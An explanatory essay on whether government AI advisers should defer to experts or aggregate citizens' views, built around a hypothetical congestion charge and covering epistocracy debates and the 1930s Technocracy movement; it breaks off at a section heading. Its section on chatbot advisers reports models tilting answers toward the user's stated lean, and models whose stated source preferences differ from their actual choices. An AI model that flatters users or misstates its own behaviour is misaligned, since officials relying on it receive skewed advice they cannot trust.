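# Should AI advisory systems in government defer to experts or aggregate citizens' views?

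## What would it mean for a government AI adviser to favour experts or citizens?

An AI adviser is an AI system that gives analysis or recommendations to officials or legislators, who make the formal decision. It may summarise research, sort letters from the public, compare options or draft a minister's briefing. Such systems are already common in government. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) reports that by about the end of 2024 a fifth of legislative staff in US states used AI and another two fifths were considering it. *Ministers* (Murray, 2026), a written answer to the UK Parliament, describes official prompts for drafting advice to ministers. Civil servants must then check the draft's accuracy and sources. The Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI* set out the general rule that people remain responsible for decisions and staff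 must be able to challenge and override what a system produces.

Even with this formal responsibility, the briefing has a lot of influence on the decision. A councillor with twenty minutes and a two-page summary works mostly from that summary, where the space has already been divided between specialists' and residents' views.

Two British tools draw on very different source material. Policy Atlas, a prototype from the research foundation Nesta, works from evidence. A policymaker types in a question, and a language model suggests narrower versions of it. The tool then searches an index of more than 250 million research publications and another of roughly 18 million government and think-tank documents, according to Nesta's *Using AI to generate policy blueprints*. It screens the results for relevance, extracts policies that others have tried, and rates the evidence for each.

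Consult, a tool built by the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), processes public responses to government consultations, in which anyone may comment on a proposal. According to DSIT's *Consult*, a public record from May 2025, the software labels each free-text reply as agreeing or disagreeing, generates a list of topics, merges duplicates, rewords the topics neutrally and assigns each reply to the topics it touches. Officials can view and edit the results on a dashboard. The tool makes no policy decisions. The Department for Transport, which runs around 55 consultations a year, has a similar tool.

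Policy Atlas includes residents' views only if a researcher or an institution has written about them, while Consult includes research only if a respondent mentions it. A department that uses only one of these tools has therefore partly chosen whose views it will consider.

### The congestion charge

Suppose a city council has to decide whether to charge cars for entering the centre. Its AI adviser can draw on 9 transport experts and 1,001 citizens. Transport makes a good test because expert models and public opinion often conflict. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) observes that conventional forecasting models often recommend measures that look sound in theory but falter under public scrutiny.

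A council considering a congestion charge must ask a factual question, whether the charge will cut journey times by a tenth, and a value question, whether that gain justifies the cost to poorer drivers. An answer to the factual question is a judgment, meaning a belief that can be correct or incorrect. A preference is what a person wants or ranks higher, and it need not be correct or incorrect. A driver can believe that the charge will work and still not want it. It is harder to say whether answers to the value question are judgments or preferences, because philosophers dispute how cleanly facts and values separate.

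Competence means the probability that a person judges a question correctly. For the factual question about journey times, we can assume a competence of 0.8 for each expert and 0.55 for each citizen, figures chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. They don't measure how well anyone judges fairness to poorer drivers.

"Listening to citizens" can mean at least three things here, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind:

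- Ask citizens what is true. The adviser collects 1,001 judgments on whether journeys will get shorter, and treats them as evidence about traffic.
- Ask citizens what they want. The adviser collects preferences for or against the charge, and treats them as evidence about the citizens.
- Ask what citizens would think if they were informed. This takes either a real process of learning or a guess about how one would turn out.

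In Deliberative Polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised, organisers question a sample of the public, let the participants deliberate, and then ask the same questions again. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* interprets any change in their answers as showing what the public would conclude if people had more chance to become informed and engaged.

Mixing up these requests leads to mistakes. Suppose one resident writes that the charge will only push traffic onto the ring road, and another that she cannot afford it. Consult's agreement step would presumably mark both as disagreeing, though it might sort them into different topics. An official who sees only the total number who disagree could conclude that the public expects the charge to fail, when many of those people expect it to work but worry about paying it.

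Treating the 1,001 respondents as separate individuals is open to objection. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that research on AI and democracy too readily treats citizens as individuals whose ready-made beliefs need only be collected efficiently. According to the essay, people form political views inside unions, churches, parties and campaigns, and they bargain over interests that they do not set aside. If this is right, a sample of residents misses something that a drivers' association or a tenants' group would contribute. The hypothetical city keeps the simpler assumption of separate respondents because the mathematics of voting depends on it.

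### Experts, the many, and the names for favouring each

Deference means adopting a source's judgment because of who gave it, without assessing the reasons for it. Aggregation is a rule that turns many people's judgments or preferences into one collective result. The two overlap, although people often treat them as rivals and associate deference with experts and aggregation with citizens. Experts who disagree also need an aggregation rule, and a council that adopts the majority view of its residents without examining their reasons is deferring to them.

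An expert is someone whose training and experience make them more likely than most people to judge questions in a particular field correctly. That advantage is limited to their field, so skill in modelling traffic flow does not qualify someone to say how much weight a night-shift cleaner's extra costs should get.

Epistocracy gives more political power to people with more knowledge or competence, for instance through extra votes. Technocracy is full or partial government by technical experts. A central bank that sets interest rates independently of elected politicians is a partial example. Technocrats want specialists in technical posts, whereas epistocrats could give extra power to well-informed voters who hold no such post.

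Epistemic democracy is the view that democracy is justified at least partly because it tends to reach good or correct decisions. This view requires a standard by which decisions can be correct. Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges*, quotes the philosopher Joshua Cohen's 1986 account, which starts from a standard that does not depend on the outcome of the vote and treats voting as a cognitive act. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, point out that the mathematical results on group accuracy also assume that one of the two options is objectively right or better. Someone who values democracy purely for its fair procedure does not need this assumption, and can defend a vote on the charge even if there is no correct answer.

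An adviser that relies heavily on the nine experts does not turn the city into an epistocracy, because the councillors still vote and the residents still elect them. The less often the councillors depart from the advice, the closer the city comes to being one.

### Where the weighting enters

An AI adviser can come to favour experts or citizens through the sources it reads, its training and instructions, the rule that combines its inputs, and the way it presents results to officials.

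Even within a chosen database, language models favour some sources over others. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 models search for products, hotels and scholarly papers, and compared pairs of results in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other. When a model picked exactly one of the pair, it picked the worse item a median of 68% of the time if that item came from a source it favoured and the better item came from one it disfavoured, compared with 2% if the sources were reversed.

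Some favouritism of this kind is reasonable. When Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) attached different publication names to equivalent papers in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, models chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons on medical topics but only 19% on computer vision. More awkwardly for a government, the preferences that models stated often differed from those they showed in use, and telling them to favour no news source did little to change which stories they picked. Khan and colleagues used mostly small models that are now old, but Song and colleagues found strong preferences in newer ones. Neither team tested a professor's report against a resident's letter, so the size of the effect in a council briefing is unknown.

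Training brings in people whom the city never consulted. In one standard method, developers show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, fit a score that predicts those choices, and train the model to give answers that score highly. The people disagree, and the data usually do not record why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that in that case the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option a point for every rival a voter places below it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this ranking can therefore go against the majority.

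Suppose 551 citizens rank a flat congestion charge first, a charge with a discount for low earners second, and no charge last. Another 450 rank the discounted charge first, no charge second, and the flat charge last. Under majority rule, the flat charge wins. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, the discounted charge wins by 1,451 points to 1,102. Many people would call that a sensible compromise, but it still depends on the choice of voting rule, and a developer who trains a model this way makes that choice without putting it to a vote.

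Instructions can shift the result as much as training does. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, invented a hundred American voters and had language models cast their votes in two ways. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated what would serve the person best. In one version of the trustee set-up, the model scored each option from the voter's point of view in the short term, S, and in the long term, L, and combined the scores as

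U = αS + (1 − α)L,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers set. The vote went to the option with the higher U. Take a driver for whom the charge scores 30 in the short term and 70 in the long term, while no charge scores 60 and 50. At α = 0.5 the trustee votes against the charge, by 55 to 50. At α = 0.3 it votes in favour, by 58 to 53. The driver has not changed at all.

Support among the invented voters for limiting carbon emissions, which experts broadly favour, rose from 75% under delegate instructions to nearly 100% under trustee instructions. Support for raising immigration, where Fulay and colleagues saw no expert consensus, rose from 59% to 92%, towards the models' default position. The models' defaults also matched expert opinion on every consensus topic, so the experiment cannot show whether trustee instructions moved the voters towards expert opinion or towards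 the models' defaults. The models date from before 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. The design choice will remain, though, because a trustee simulates what citizens would think if informed, and someone has to set α.

Weights may appear as actual numbers only in the combining rule. One such rule counts a vote for the charge as +1 and a vote against as −1, multiplies each vote by that person's weight, and adds up the results. The charge passes if the total is above zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls this weighted majority rule. Suppose all nine experts say the charge will cut journey times by a tenth and vote for it, while citizens vote 441 for and 560 against. With equal weights, the total is −110 and the charge fails. If each expert counts as 14 citizens, the total rises to 7 and the charge passes.

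Policy Atlas ranks kinds of document instead of people. Its scale, described in *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool*, puts systematic reviews, which pool the results of many studies, at the top and expert opinion at the bottom. A tool can therefore rely heavily on expert research while giving little weight to what the city's nine experts think. The developers concede that their ranking reflects "a particular evidence-based worldview", and keep lower-ranked material visible because a policymaker may need to know how people experienced a service.

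The last step, displaying the results, is easy to overlook. A chart of how many replies raised each topic counts each reply once, regardless of how good its reasons were. A star rating indicates quality but can hide how it was judged. Users of an early version of Policy Atlas could not tell where its stars came from, so the developers now show the type of evidence and an explanation beside the score.

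When the adviser is a chatbot, the official's own wording matters too. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) measured how strongly models' answers to policy questions were pulled by the lean in the user's request and by the model's own opinion. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the user's lean had a pull of 2.75 on the study's scale, and the model's opinion 0.19. Grok 4.6's own opinion had a strong pull, at 1.52. Claude Sonnet 5 reached no verdict in 89% of its answers. A councillor who already likes the charge might therefore get encouragement, contradiction or no verdict from the same evidence, depending on which model the city bought.

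### Weights that nobody wrote down

Most systems weight experts against citizens implicitly, without a line stating that, say, one expert counts as 14 citizens. In social choice theory, an aggregation rule is a mapping from inputs to outputs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it need not come with explicit instructions. Any adviser that turns expert reports and citizens' replies into a recommendation applies such a rule.

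An auditor could estimate the weight the adviser gives to experts and citizens. The auditor would keep the citizens' replies fixed, reverse the nine experts' judgments and run the adviser again, then restore the experts' judgments and reverse the citizens' replies. If only reversing the experts' judgments changes the recommendation, the adviser favours experts on that question. With a language model, the auditor would need many runs, since the same input can produce different answers and the weight may shift with the topic, as it did for the medical journal.

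Telling the system to treat everyone equally does not avoid this problem. Citizens get 99% of the total weight if every person counts equally, but if the two groups count equally, each expert counts as much as 111 citizens. Both are defensible readings of "equally", and a system given only that word will settle on a weighting somewhere between the two or outside that range.

Staff also give some views more weight through the work they do outside the software. For a review of the water industry, Consult sorted tens of thousands of responses into themes. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the team also reviewed responses from stakeholders in detail by hand. There may have been good reasons for this, but it meant some responses got closer attention than others, and no setting in the software records that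 difference.

Advice without AI has the same problem, and it is sometimes worse. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, recalls watching four men from the same school settle a policy overnight in Downing Street for announcement the next morning. They gave no weight to the views of anyone outside the room.

People can at least contest weights that are explicit. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes the history of the algorithm that allocates donor kidneys in the United States, where the weight on a factor such as age could decide who lived. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but then had to share it with patients and donor families. It took ten years to agree on a version that most of them could accept.

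## Does greater knowledge justify giving experts more weight?

The nine transport experts can win the congestion-charge vote only if each of them counts as at least 14 citizens. Anyone who proposes such a weight owes the citizens a reason, and the usual reason is that experts know more. The philosopher David Estlund, who introduced the word "epistocracy", split this argument into three premises. Jason Brennan, the best-known defender of epistocracy, sets them out in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011):

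1. Truth: at least some political questions have correct answers.
2. Knowledge: some citizens know more of those answers than others.
3. Authority: their greater knowledge justifies giving them political authority over people who know less.

In the city, the truth premise holds for journey times at least, and the knowledge premise holds because we assumed the experts are more competent on that question. Estlund accepts both premises in general but rejects the authority premise. A nutritionist may know which diet would be good for you, but has no right to make you follow it. Estlund calls inferring that someone who knows better should be in charge the expert/boss fallacy.

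### From Plato to extra votes

Plato thought that political authority belonged to the people most able to use it wisely and justly. Aristotle replied that even the wisest person should not decide alone. Estlund explains this reply in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003) with a standardised test. The best student in a class would do worse alone than the top several students working together, even though adding the others lowers the group's average ability. Aristotle allowed an exception for someone so much wiser than everyone else that consulting the others would only do harm.

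Aristotle's point supports wide discussion but doesn't show that everyone should have an equal vote. Estlund observes that the wise could listen to everybody and then go into a separate room to decide. In the nineteenth century John Stuart Mill proposed a compromise, plural voting, in which everyone would have at least one vote and better-educated people would have more. He wanted to stop the largest class from passing laws in its own interest without having to persuade anyone else. He also thought that political institutions should recognise that some opinions are worth more than others.

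Mill's scheme is harder to dismiss than Plato's because it is much easier to tell who has a degree than who is wise. But Mill added the condition that a person with less influence should be able to understand why someone else has more, and to see that the arrangement is just.

### The competence principle

Brennan tries to argue without the authority premise. He begins with three bad juries. One convicts the defendant after ignoring the trial, another because of a conspiracy theory, and the third because he is a Muslim. Brennan thinks a government that knows this must not enforce the verdicts, even if the defendant happens to be guilty. He compares such a government to a doctor who lets a witchdoctor choose a prescription by reading alphabet soup. Even if the drug turns out to be the right one, the doctor has wronged the patient by taking the risk.

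These cases lead him to the competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to deprive people of life, liberty or property by force, or to change their life prospects significantly, as a result of a decision by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body. The same applies when a generally competent body makes that particular decision incompetently or unreasonably. A jury that handled its earlier cases well still has no right to enforce a verdict it reached incompetently. Munn, a writer on votes for the young, quotes another wording in which such a decision is only "presumed to be unjust", which leaves room for a defence in special cases.

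Like jury verdicts, government decisions can be momentous, and nobody can opt out of them. Voters choose governments, so Brennan applies the principle to voters too. He concludes that universal suffrage is unjust in practice because it subjects innocent people to the choices of incompetent voters.

One reply is that an electorate might be competent as a body even if many of its members are not. Brennan answers that we would throw out a jury's guilty verdict on a black defendant if some jurors turned out to be racist, however reasonable the others were. He also says that the mathematical models in which voters' errors cancel out do not describe real democracies. Whether he is right about that depends on whether real electorates meet the conditions of the jury theorems.

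Brennan thinks his argument is more modest than the one Estlund attacks, since he claims only that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be. The difference is smaller than it looks, because excluding some voters gives the rest a larger share of the power. If an exam removed 600 of the 1,001 citizens from the charge vote, the share held by each of the 410 remaining voters, including the experts, would rise from 1/1,010 to 1/410. The other 600 would still have to pay the charge those 410 chose.

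The competence principle gives a reason to set a minimum standard, but not to rank the people who meet it. Even if Brennan is right, his principle alone cannot justify counting one expert as 14 competent citizens.

Brennan has discussed several ways of putting epistocracy into practice, some of which other people devised:

| Proposal | How it would work | What it would mean for the charge |
|---|---|---|
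| Restricted suffrage | Only people who pass a voter exam can vote | Residents who fail have no vote |
| Extra votes | Everyone votes, and people with more knowledge have more votes | An expert might count as 14 citizens |
| Epistocratic council | Anyone who passes a demanding exam can join a council with a veto over laws | The council could block a charge that elected councillors had approved |
| Enfranchisement lottery | A random draw picks possible voters, who must do competence-building exercises before they vote | A few hundred trained residents decide |
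| Votes corrected for demographics | Everyone votes, and the government calculates what the public would want if it were fully informed | The calculated result replaces the raw count |

He doesn't claim to know that these would work. In 2011 he conceded that a governing party might rewrite a voter exam to keep its opponents' supporters from voting, and suggested trying the exam first in one fairly uncorrupt American state, such as New Hampshire.

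### What voters know

The argument also needs evidence that many voters are incompetent. Brennan relies heavily on the economist Bryan Caplan, who used the Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy to compare the public's beliefs with those of economists. Mulligan's *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* (2015) summarises the four biases Caplan reported. Compared with economists, the public underestimates the benefits of markets, of dealing with foreigners and of saving labour, and is too pessimistic about the economy. The differences do not favour one party. The public was more likely than economists to blame slow growth on high taxes and welfare, but less likely to think that trade agreements and workforce reductions help the economy.

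Caplan's comparison uses economists' answers as the standard, so it measures the public's errors only where the economists are right. Some of the questions may also mix facts with values. Someone who says job cuts are bad for the economy may be thinking of the people who lose their jobs, while an economist may be thinking of total output.

The political scientist Scott Althaus used different data and did not treat one profession as the standard. According to Brennan, he estimated what an "enlightened public" would prefer, meaning a public with the same demographics as the United States but in which every citizen has full factual knowledge of politics. Its preferences differed systematically from those of the real public.

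As a simplified example of the method, suppose half the city's residents have low incomes and half have higher incomes, and everyone takes a short test of facts about transport and local government. Among low earners, 20% pass, and 50% of those who pass support the charge, compared with 30% of those who fail. Among higher earners, 60% pass, and 70% of those who pass support the charge, compared with 50% of those who fail.

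In a normal vote, the charge gets 48% and loses. If only the people who passed could vote, it would get 65%, partly because three quarters of them are higher earners. The enlightened-preference method keeps the two income groups at their true size and assumes that everyone in each group would think like the members who passed. Support would then be 50% among lower earners and 70% among higher earners, so the charge would win with the average, 60%. Real studies adjust for many characteristics at once, but the reasoning is the same.

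These studies matter because random mistakes tend to cancel out in a large vote, while systematic ones do not. Brennan goes further and says that if Caplan and Althaus are right, voters do worse than random at choosing leaders and policies. That doesn't follow, because informed and uninformed people can differ systematically even if both groups are right more often than not.

Brennan also cites Andrew Healy's finding that voters punish incumbents for bad weather, and Diana Mutz's finding that the most politically active citizens tend to be what he calls "cartoon ideologues". Mutz's finding complicates his argument, since many of the people who follow politics closely enough to pass a voter exam may be these ideologues.

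### A test that everyone could accept

Estlund's main objection would apply even if voters were as ignorant as Brennan fears. It rests on his qualified acceptability requirement, under which nobody has authority or legitimate coercive power over another person without a justification acceptable from every qualified point of view. Legitimacy here means the right to make decisions that bind others, whether or not people accept those decisions.

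Estlund (2009) says he chose the bland word "qualified" to avoid misleading associations with the ordinary idea of a reasonable person. An objection can be mistaken and still be qualified, though presumably not if the complaint is that the system fails to make the objector king. Estlund does not specify where the line falls between such extremes, which makes the requirement hard to apply with confidence.

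A voter exam seems to fail the requirement. Everybody might agree that some voters are incompetent and still disagree about which ones. Brennan himself describes Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates but follows the advice of her clever and reasonable sister. Sally may be a competent voter, but she would fail the exam. Another voter may lose her vote for not knowing any economics, even though she thinks one candidate is such a threat to civil liberties that economics is irrelevant to this election.

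Brennan accepts for the sake of argument that an exam would be unjust for these reasons, but argues that universal suffrage is worse. Voting-age laws also draw an arbitrary line that a reasonable person could reject, since some 17-year-olds would vote better than some adults, yet few people find those laws outrageous. He says a well-run exam would be about as unjust as a voting age, while universal suffrage is about as unjust as enforcing the verdicts of juries we know to be incompetent.

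Both comparisons have weaknesses. We can condemn the three juries because their members admit how they decided, or because we have equally strong evidence. We rarely have such good evidence about the majority in a particular election, and surveys of voters in general do not provide it. Munn also finds present voting-age laws unjust to the competent young people they exclude, but giving those people the vote would correct this without taking anyone else's vote away.

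*Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* points to another difference between age requirements and exams for voting. No government can stop a child from reaching 18, but people who hold power because of their education can choose not to improve other people's schools. Critics of an education requirement for voting made this argument in the United States after the abolition of slavery. One legislator asked what would happen if a state adopted the requirement and then failed to educate the people it excluded.

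### The demographic objection

*Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* reports that on tests of political knowledge in the United States, black and Hispanic citizens consistently score lower than non-Hispanic white citizens, and women lower than men, partly because of unequal access to schools and workplaces where people pick up such knowledge. Allocating political power by exam would therefore shift it towards people who are already better off. The demographic objection to epistocracy starts from these disparities. Brennan distinguishes two versions of it in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* (2018).

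According to the fairness version, the unequal representation is unjust whatever decisions it produces. Brennan replies in *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020) that real democracies have the same defect, because richer people, the employed and ethnic majorities vote at higher rates, even in countries with compulsory voting. He ranks eight systems from least to most extra power for advantaged voters. Votes corrected for demographics come first and the enfranchisement lottery second, followed by democracy with compulsory voting and then democracy with voluntary voting.

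That ranking is Brennan's rough estimate, and it counts against some of his own proposals. Extra votes come seventh, and restricted suffrage, which he defended in 2011, comes last. In it, he also treats low turnout and exclusion as the same kind of problem, although a resident who skips one election can vote in the next without anyone's permission.

On the results version, an educated electorate may decide badly. Estlund grants that education helps people govern wisely, but suggests that educated people may also have traits that cancel the benefit. If the people who sought education were more racist than the rest, even after being educated, giving them extra votes could make decisions worse. Estlund does not claim to know that this is so, but argues that a person could hold the worry without being disqualified, which is enough for the scheme to fail his requirement.

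Brennan answers that people mostly vote for what they take to be the common good, so privileged voters would not simply help themselves. Vandamme (2019), in *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, accepts the evidence for this but finds the answer inadequate, because a person's idea of the common good depends on their position in society. Somebody who sincerely wants to help poorer drivers may not know what those drivers need. An exam for impartiality cannot solve this problem, because candidates can fake impartiality and people are not equally impartial in every situation.

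### How knowledge can help everyone and still select worse voters

Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* (2021), show that the problem is much wider than race, class or prejudice. They compare political knowledge to statins, drugs that lower the risk of heart disease. Even though statins help each patient, people who take them can have a higher average risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to people whose risk was high to begin with.

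One vote almost never decides an election, so most people have little practical reason to study politics. Many of those who do study it may want arguments for views they already hold. An exam on political knowledge would then select for partisanship as well as knowledge.

To see how this could affect the city, suppose the charge will in fact shorten journeys, and consider 1,000 citizens. Half are campaigners, who have read a great deal about the charge because they dislike it. The other half have no strong view and little reason to read about it. In an exam on the facts of the scheme, 400 campaigners and 100 of the others pass. Knowing the facts makes anyone 10 percentage points more likely to judge correctly that journeys will get shorter. Without the facts, campaigners would be right 35% of the time and the others 65%.

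| | Passed the exam | Failed the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigners | 400 people, 45% correct | 100 people, 35% correct |
| Others | 100 people, 75% correct | 400 people, 65% correct |
| Together | 500 people, 51% correct | 500 people, 59% correct |

The average across all 1,000 citizens is 55%. It would fall to 51% if only the people who passed could vote, even though knowledge improved the judgment of everyone who had it.

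The difference between the people who pass and those who fail is

D = k − g(p − f),

where k is the benefit of knowledge, g is how much less accurate campaigners are than others with the same knowledge, and p and f are the shares of campaigners among those who pass and those who fail. Here D = 0.10 − 0.30 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.08. If g were only 0.10, D would be +0.04 and the exam would help. To measure g, somebody would have to know the correct answers to a wide range of political questions, and people disagree about those answers in the first place.

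Ingham and Wiens conclude that we have no reason to expect epistocracy to do better than democracy, and so no reason to take it seriously as a practical proposal, though they do not claim it would do worse. This seems slightly too strong. If the hidden differences were as likely to help the people who pass as to hurt them, D would still be positive on average, because k is positive. Ingham and Wiens therefore need a reason to think such an even balance is unlikely, and partisan motives are a plausible one. Even so, a plausible guess about the average value of D is a weak basis for taking away people's votes.

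Their argument also applies to the two systems Brennan ranks highest. Correcting votes for demographics compares people with the same income, race and sex, but it cannot adjust for unmeasured motives. If the low earners who passed the city's test were mostly campaigners for the charge, the calculation would wrongly count their enthusiasm as an effect of knowledge and attribute it to every low earner in the city.

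The enfranchisement lottery works better in its original form, proposed by the philosopher Claudio López-Guerra, which draws people at random and gives a vote to everyone who takes part in the training. As long as nearly everyone drawn takes part, perhaps because the city pays them well, the voters are typical residents who know more. Brennan's version adds a test at the end, which partisans may pass more often than others.

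### The same objection to democracy

Mulligan proposes that an objection to epistocracy fails if it would also show democracy to be unjustifiable, and he argues that the demographic objection fails for this reason. A reasonable person could worry that Caplan's four biases, or racism, cancel any benefit of having many voters. Mulligan thinks the evidence for that worry is better than Estlund's evidence about the educated, since Estlund allows objections based on harmful features that nobody can test for or even name.

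Estlund defends equal voting by arguing that it needs less justification than unequal voting. The losers of an ordinary vote may win the next one, but under unequal suffrage some people are formally and permanently subject to others. Mulligan answers that if coercion is what needs justifying, the natural default is no government at all. Brennan adds that people could retake a voter qualification exam, so nobody need be permanently excluded. But retakes help only people with the time and schooling to pass eventually.

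Mulligan's objection does not defeat the selection-bias argument, because Ingham and Wiens never claim that universal suffrage leads to better decisions. But their scepticism also applies to democratic reforms, which is uncomfortable for democrats. People who gain power under such a reform, such as a lower voting age or closer political control of a central bank, may also have hidden traits that make their decisions worse. In a city where engineers had always set the road charges, nobody could be sure that letting residents vote would improve the charges. When women were campaigning for the vote, someone could have raised a similar doubt about the claim that their votes would lead to better decisions.

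If nobody can predict which group will judge better, the argument favors whichever system is already in place. Supporters of wider voting rights then have to rely on arguments about fairness, or on results from places that have widened them.

### Elections as a way of selecting for competence

Citizens of a representative democracy already hand most decisions to a small group of people. For this reason, Landa and Pevnick, in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy* (2020), reject the choice between democracy and epistocracy that most writers in this debate assume a society must make. They argue that there are two ways well-designed elections can make this group unusually competent.

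Holding office can make an ordinary person more competent. A councillor on a council of 40 is far more likely to cast the deciding vote than one resident among 1,001, so she has more reason to study the charge carefully. She may also lose her seat if it goes badly. Landa and Pevnick think both incentives are necessary, because an official with influence and no fear of losing office might use that influence for her own benefit. Their argument works even if everyone is equally able before the election, so citizens don't have to agree on who is wiser.

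Elections can also select abler people. Voters compare the records of incumbents and challengers, and can remove those who do badly. It is easier to notice that traffic has got worse than to know how to fix it, so voters need less expertise than officials do. If educated councillors share a harmful bias, voters who see the bad results can replace them, whereas a voter exam has no such built-in correction.

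Landa and Pevnick describe what good institutions could achieve and admit that many real ones fall well short. Elections can favour people who are merely rich, famous or shameless. Officials may pander to voters who follow policy but misunderstand it. The correction is also weakest where a bias harms only a minority, since the majority may not mind. If the charge shortened most people's journeys but made a few hundred night workers poorer, the councillors responsible would probably be re-elected.

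On their account, councillors' own effort matters in a city with an AI adviser, because the incentives apply to people who make decisions and can lose their seats. If councillors approve whatever the system recommends, no one who faces those incentives has studied the question.

### When experts only advise

The city's nine experts only supply evidence and have no extra votes. This removes most of the fairness version of the demographic objection, because every resident still has an equal vote. It also greatly weakens the objection from qualified acceptability. That objection concerns power over other people, and giving advice, as a nutritionist does when recommending a diet, does not give the adviser authority over anyone.

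Vandamme similarly opposes letting an epistocratic council, made up of knowledgeable people, make or veto laws, but thinks it could be useful if it only wrote reports and recommendations. Positions of power attract lobbying and corruption, and a body with less at stake is more likely to reason carefully. This defence of a purely advisory role fails if the councillors who receive the advice almost always follow it. Residents can then ask again for a justification that they could accept.

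Citizens can in any case ask for a justification of the choice of experts. Estlund agrees that giving the right issues to the right experts would lead to better decisions, but he sees a difficulty in "knowing, and publicly justifying, which experts to rely on for which issues". Somebody picked these nine experts, and that choice affects the advice, because an engineer, an economist and a public health specialist would not give the same advice about a congestion charge.

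The results version of the demographic objection, and the selection-bias argument that generalises it, apply just as strongly when experts advise without voting. Both concern whether knowledgeable people judge correctly, and a biased judgment can mislead a councillor as easily as it can decide a vote. How much this matters depends on the question. Ingham and Wiens would let engineers choose between two bridge designs, because the other ways in which engineers differ from the public have little or only harmless effect on which design they prefer. Forecasting journey times is fairly similar, leaving aside how accurate such forecasts have been. Deciding how much hardship for poorer drivers is acceptable is much more like politics, where a person's income, job and neighbourhood can affect the answer.

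*Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* argues that taking away people's votes because they are judged incompetent would lead others to devalue what they say in public discussion. An AI adviser that marked residents' replies as coming from low-competence sources could similarly lead an official to devalue those replies, even on matters the residents know best, such as which early-morning buses fail to arrive.

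To limit bias among the experts themselves, Ingham and Wiens recommend the usual precautions of having experts declare their conflicts of interest and keeping those with serious conflicts off the panel. These precautions would identify a consultant whose firm hopes to install the cameras, but not the fact that all nine experts live near a train station and rarely drive to work.

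## Why did the Technocracy movement fail?

The city's nine transport experts only give advice, whereas the Technocracy movement of the 1930s wanted engineers to run all of North America, without prices, parties or elections. The movement drew intense public attention in the United States for a few months but never came close to governing. Some of historians' explanations for this would apply to any attempt to put experts in charge, and others apply only to this movement.

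### From Veblen to the Technical Alliance

The economist Thorstein Veblen supplied the main idea. In essays from 1919, later collected as *The Engineers and the Price System*, he argued that business owners held back production to keep prices high, and that the engineers who understood the machinery should replace them. He imagined a "soviet of technicians", a council of engineers that would direct industry. He did not expect one soon. As Adair recounts in *The Technocrats 1919-1967* (1970), Veblen thought the engineers would first need a long campaign of inquiry and publicity, and then an understanding with the workers in transport and the main industries.

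William Smyth, a Californian engineer, coined the word "technocracy" in the same year. His idea was more democratic than what followed, because he wanted experts to organise industry to carry out the will of the people.

Around 1920 some of Veblen's circle in New York formed the Technical Alliance, with Howard Scott as chief engineer. Scott wanted to survey the energy and resources of the whole continent. Guido Marx, whom Veblen had invited to lecture on the social role of engineers, interviewed Scott and doubted that he was a trained technician, partly because he misused technical terms. The Alliance's prospectus listed eminent members, but one of Veblen's colleagues found that nobody had consulted most of them, and Veblen complained about the use of his own name. The group did study coal, milk distribution and industrial waste. When its executive committee asked Scott for the accounts in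 1921, he refused, and the Alliance broke up with the energy survey unfinished.

### Seven months of fame

Scott spent the 1920s explaining his ideas to anyone in Greenwich Village who would listen. The Depression gave him a bigger audience. By March 1932 more than 11 million Americans had no work. Scott had revived the survey with the geophysicist M. King Hubbert, and Walter Rautenstrauch, who headed industrial engineering at Columbia University, housed it there. This group became the Committee on Technocracy. Unemployed draftsmen drew its charts of production, employment and energy use, and by August 1932 they had finished about 150 of a planned 3,000.

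In June 1932 Scott presented early results to the American Statistical Association. In August the *New York Times* reported the survey's conclusion that unemployment would keep rising until the economic system collapsed. By December Technocracy was a subject of sermons and radio jokes, and a West Coast press sold 10,000 copies of a pamphlet about it in two days.

Reporters wanted to know how the engineers would take charge. In a speech broadcast nationally by radio on 13 January 1933, Scott told bankers, industrialists and economists at the Hotel Pierre in New York that Technocracy had "no theory of the assumption of power". He also spoke badly, and one writer remembered a jumble of unfinished sentences. Columbia's president disowned the movement within a week. Rautenstrauch and three colleagues then broke with Scott, complaining about some of his statements and about confusion over the movement's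 aims.

The movement split into two rival organisations. Harold Loeb, a writer, led the Continental Committee on Technocracy, which wanted a government department to manage production under elected politicians. Scott's Technocracy Incorporated wanted to replace the politicians. Before the split, when someone asked whether the movement would be democratic, Eleanor Steele, who later married Scott, said that it would, but that Scott should always have a veto.

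The two sides met at a convention in Chicago that June. *Time* quoted Scott as saying that bayonets would line up anyone who refused to join. He denied advocating force, but the general who led one of the sponsoring groups stayed away from the final banquet. Loeb's committee collapsed in 1936.

Technocracy Incorporated, which had grey uniforms, grey cars and a salute for its leader, lasted much longer. Adair dates its peak membership to 1938–40, at least five years after the newspapers had declared the movement finished, though nobody has reliable totals. Its leaders had predicted that the price system would collapse by 1937, and then before 1940, but war production put people back to work. Canada banned the organisation from 1940 to 1943. Membership fell steadily after 1948.

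### A continent run like a telephone company

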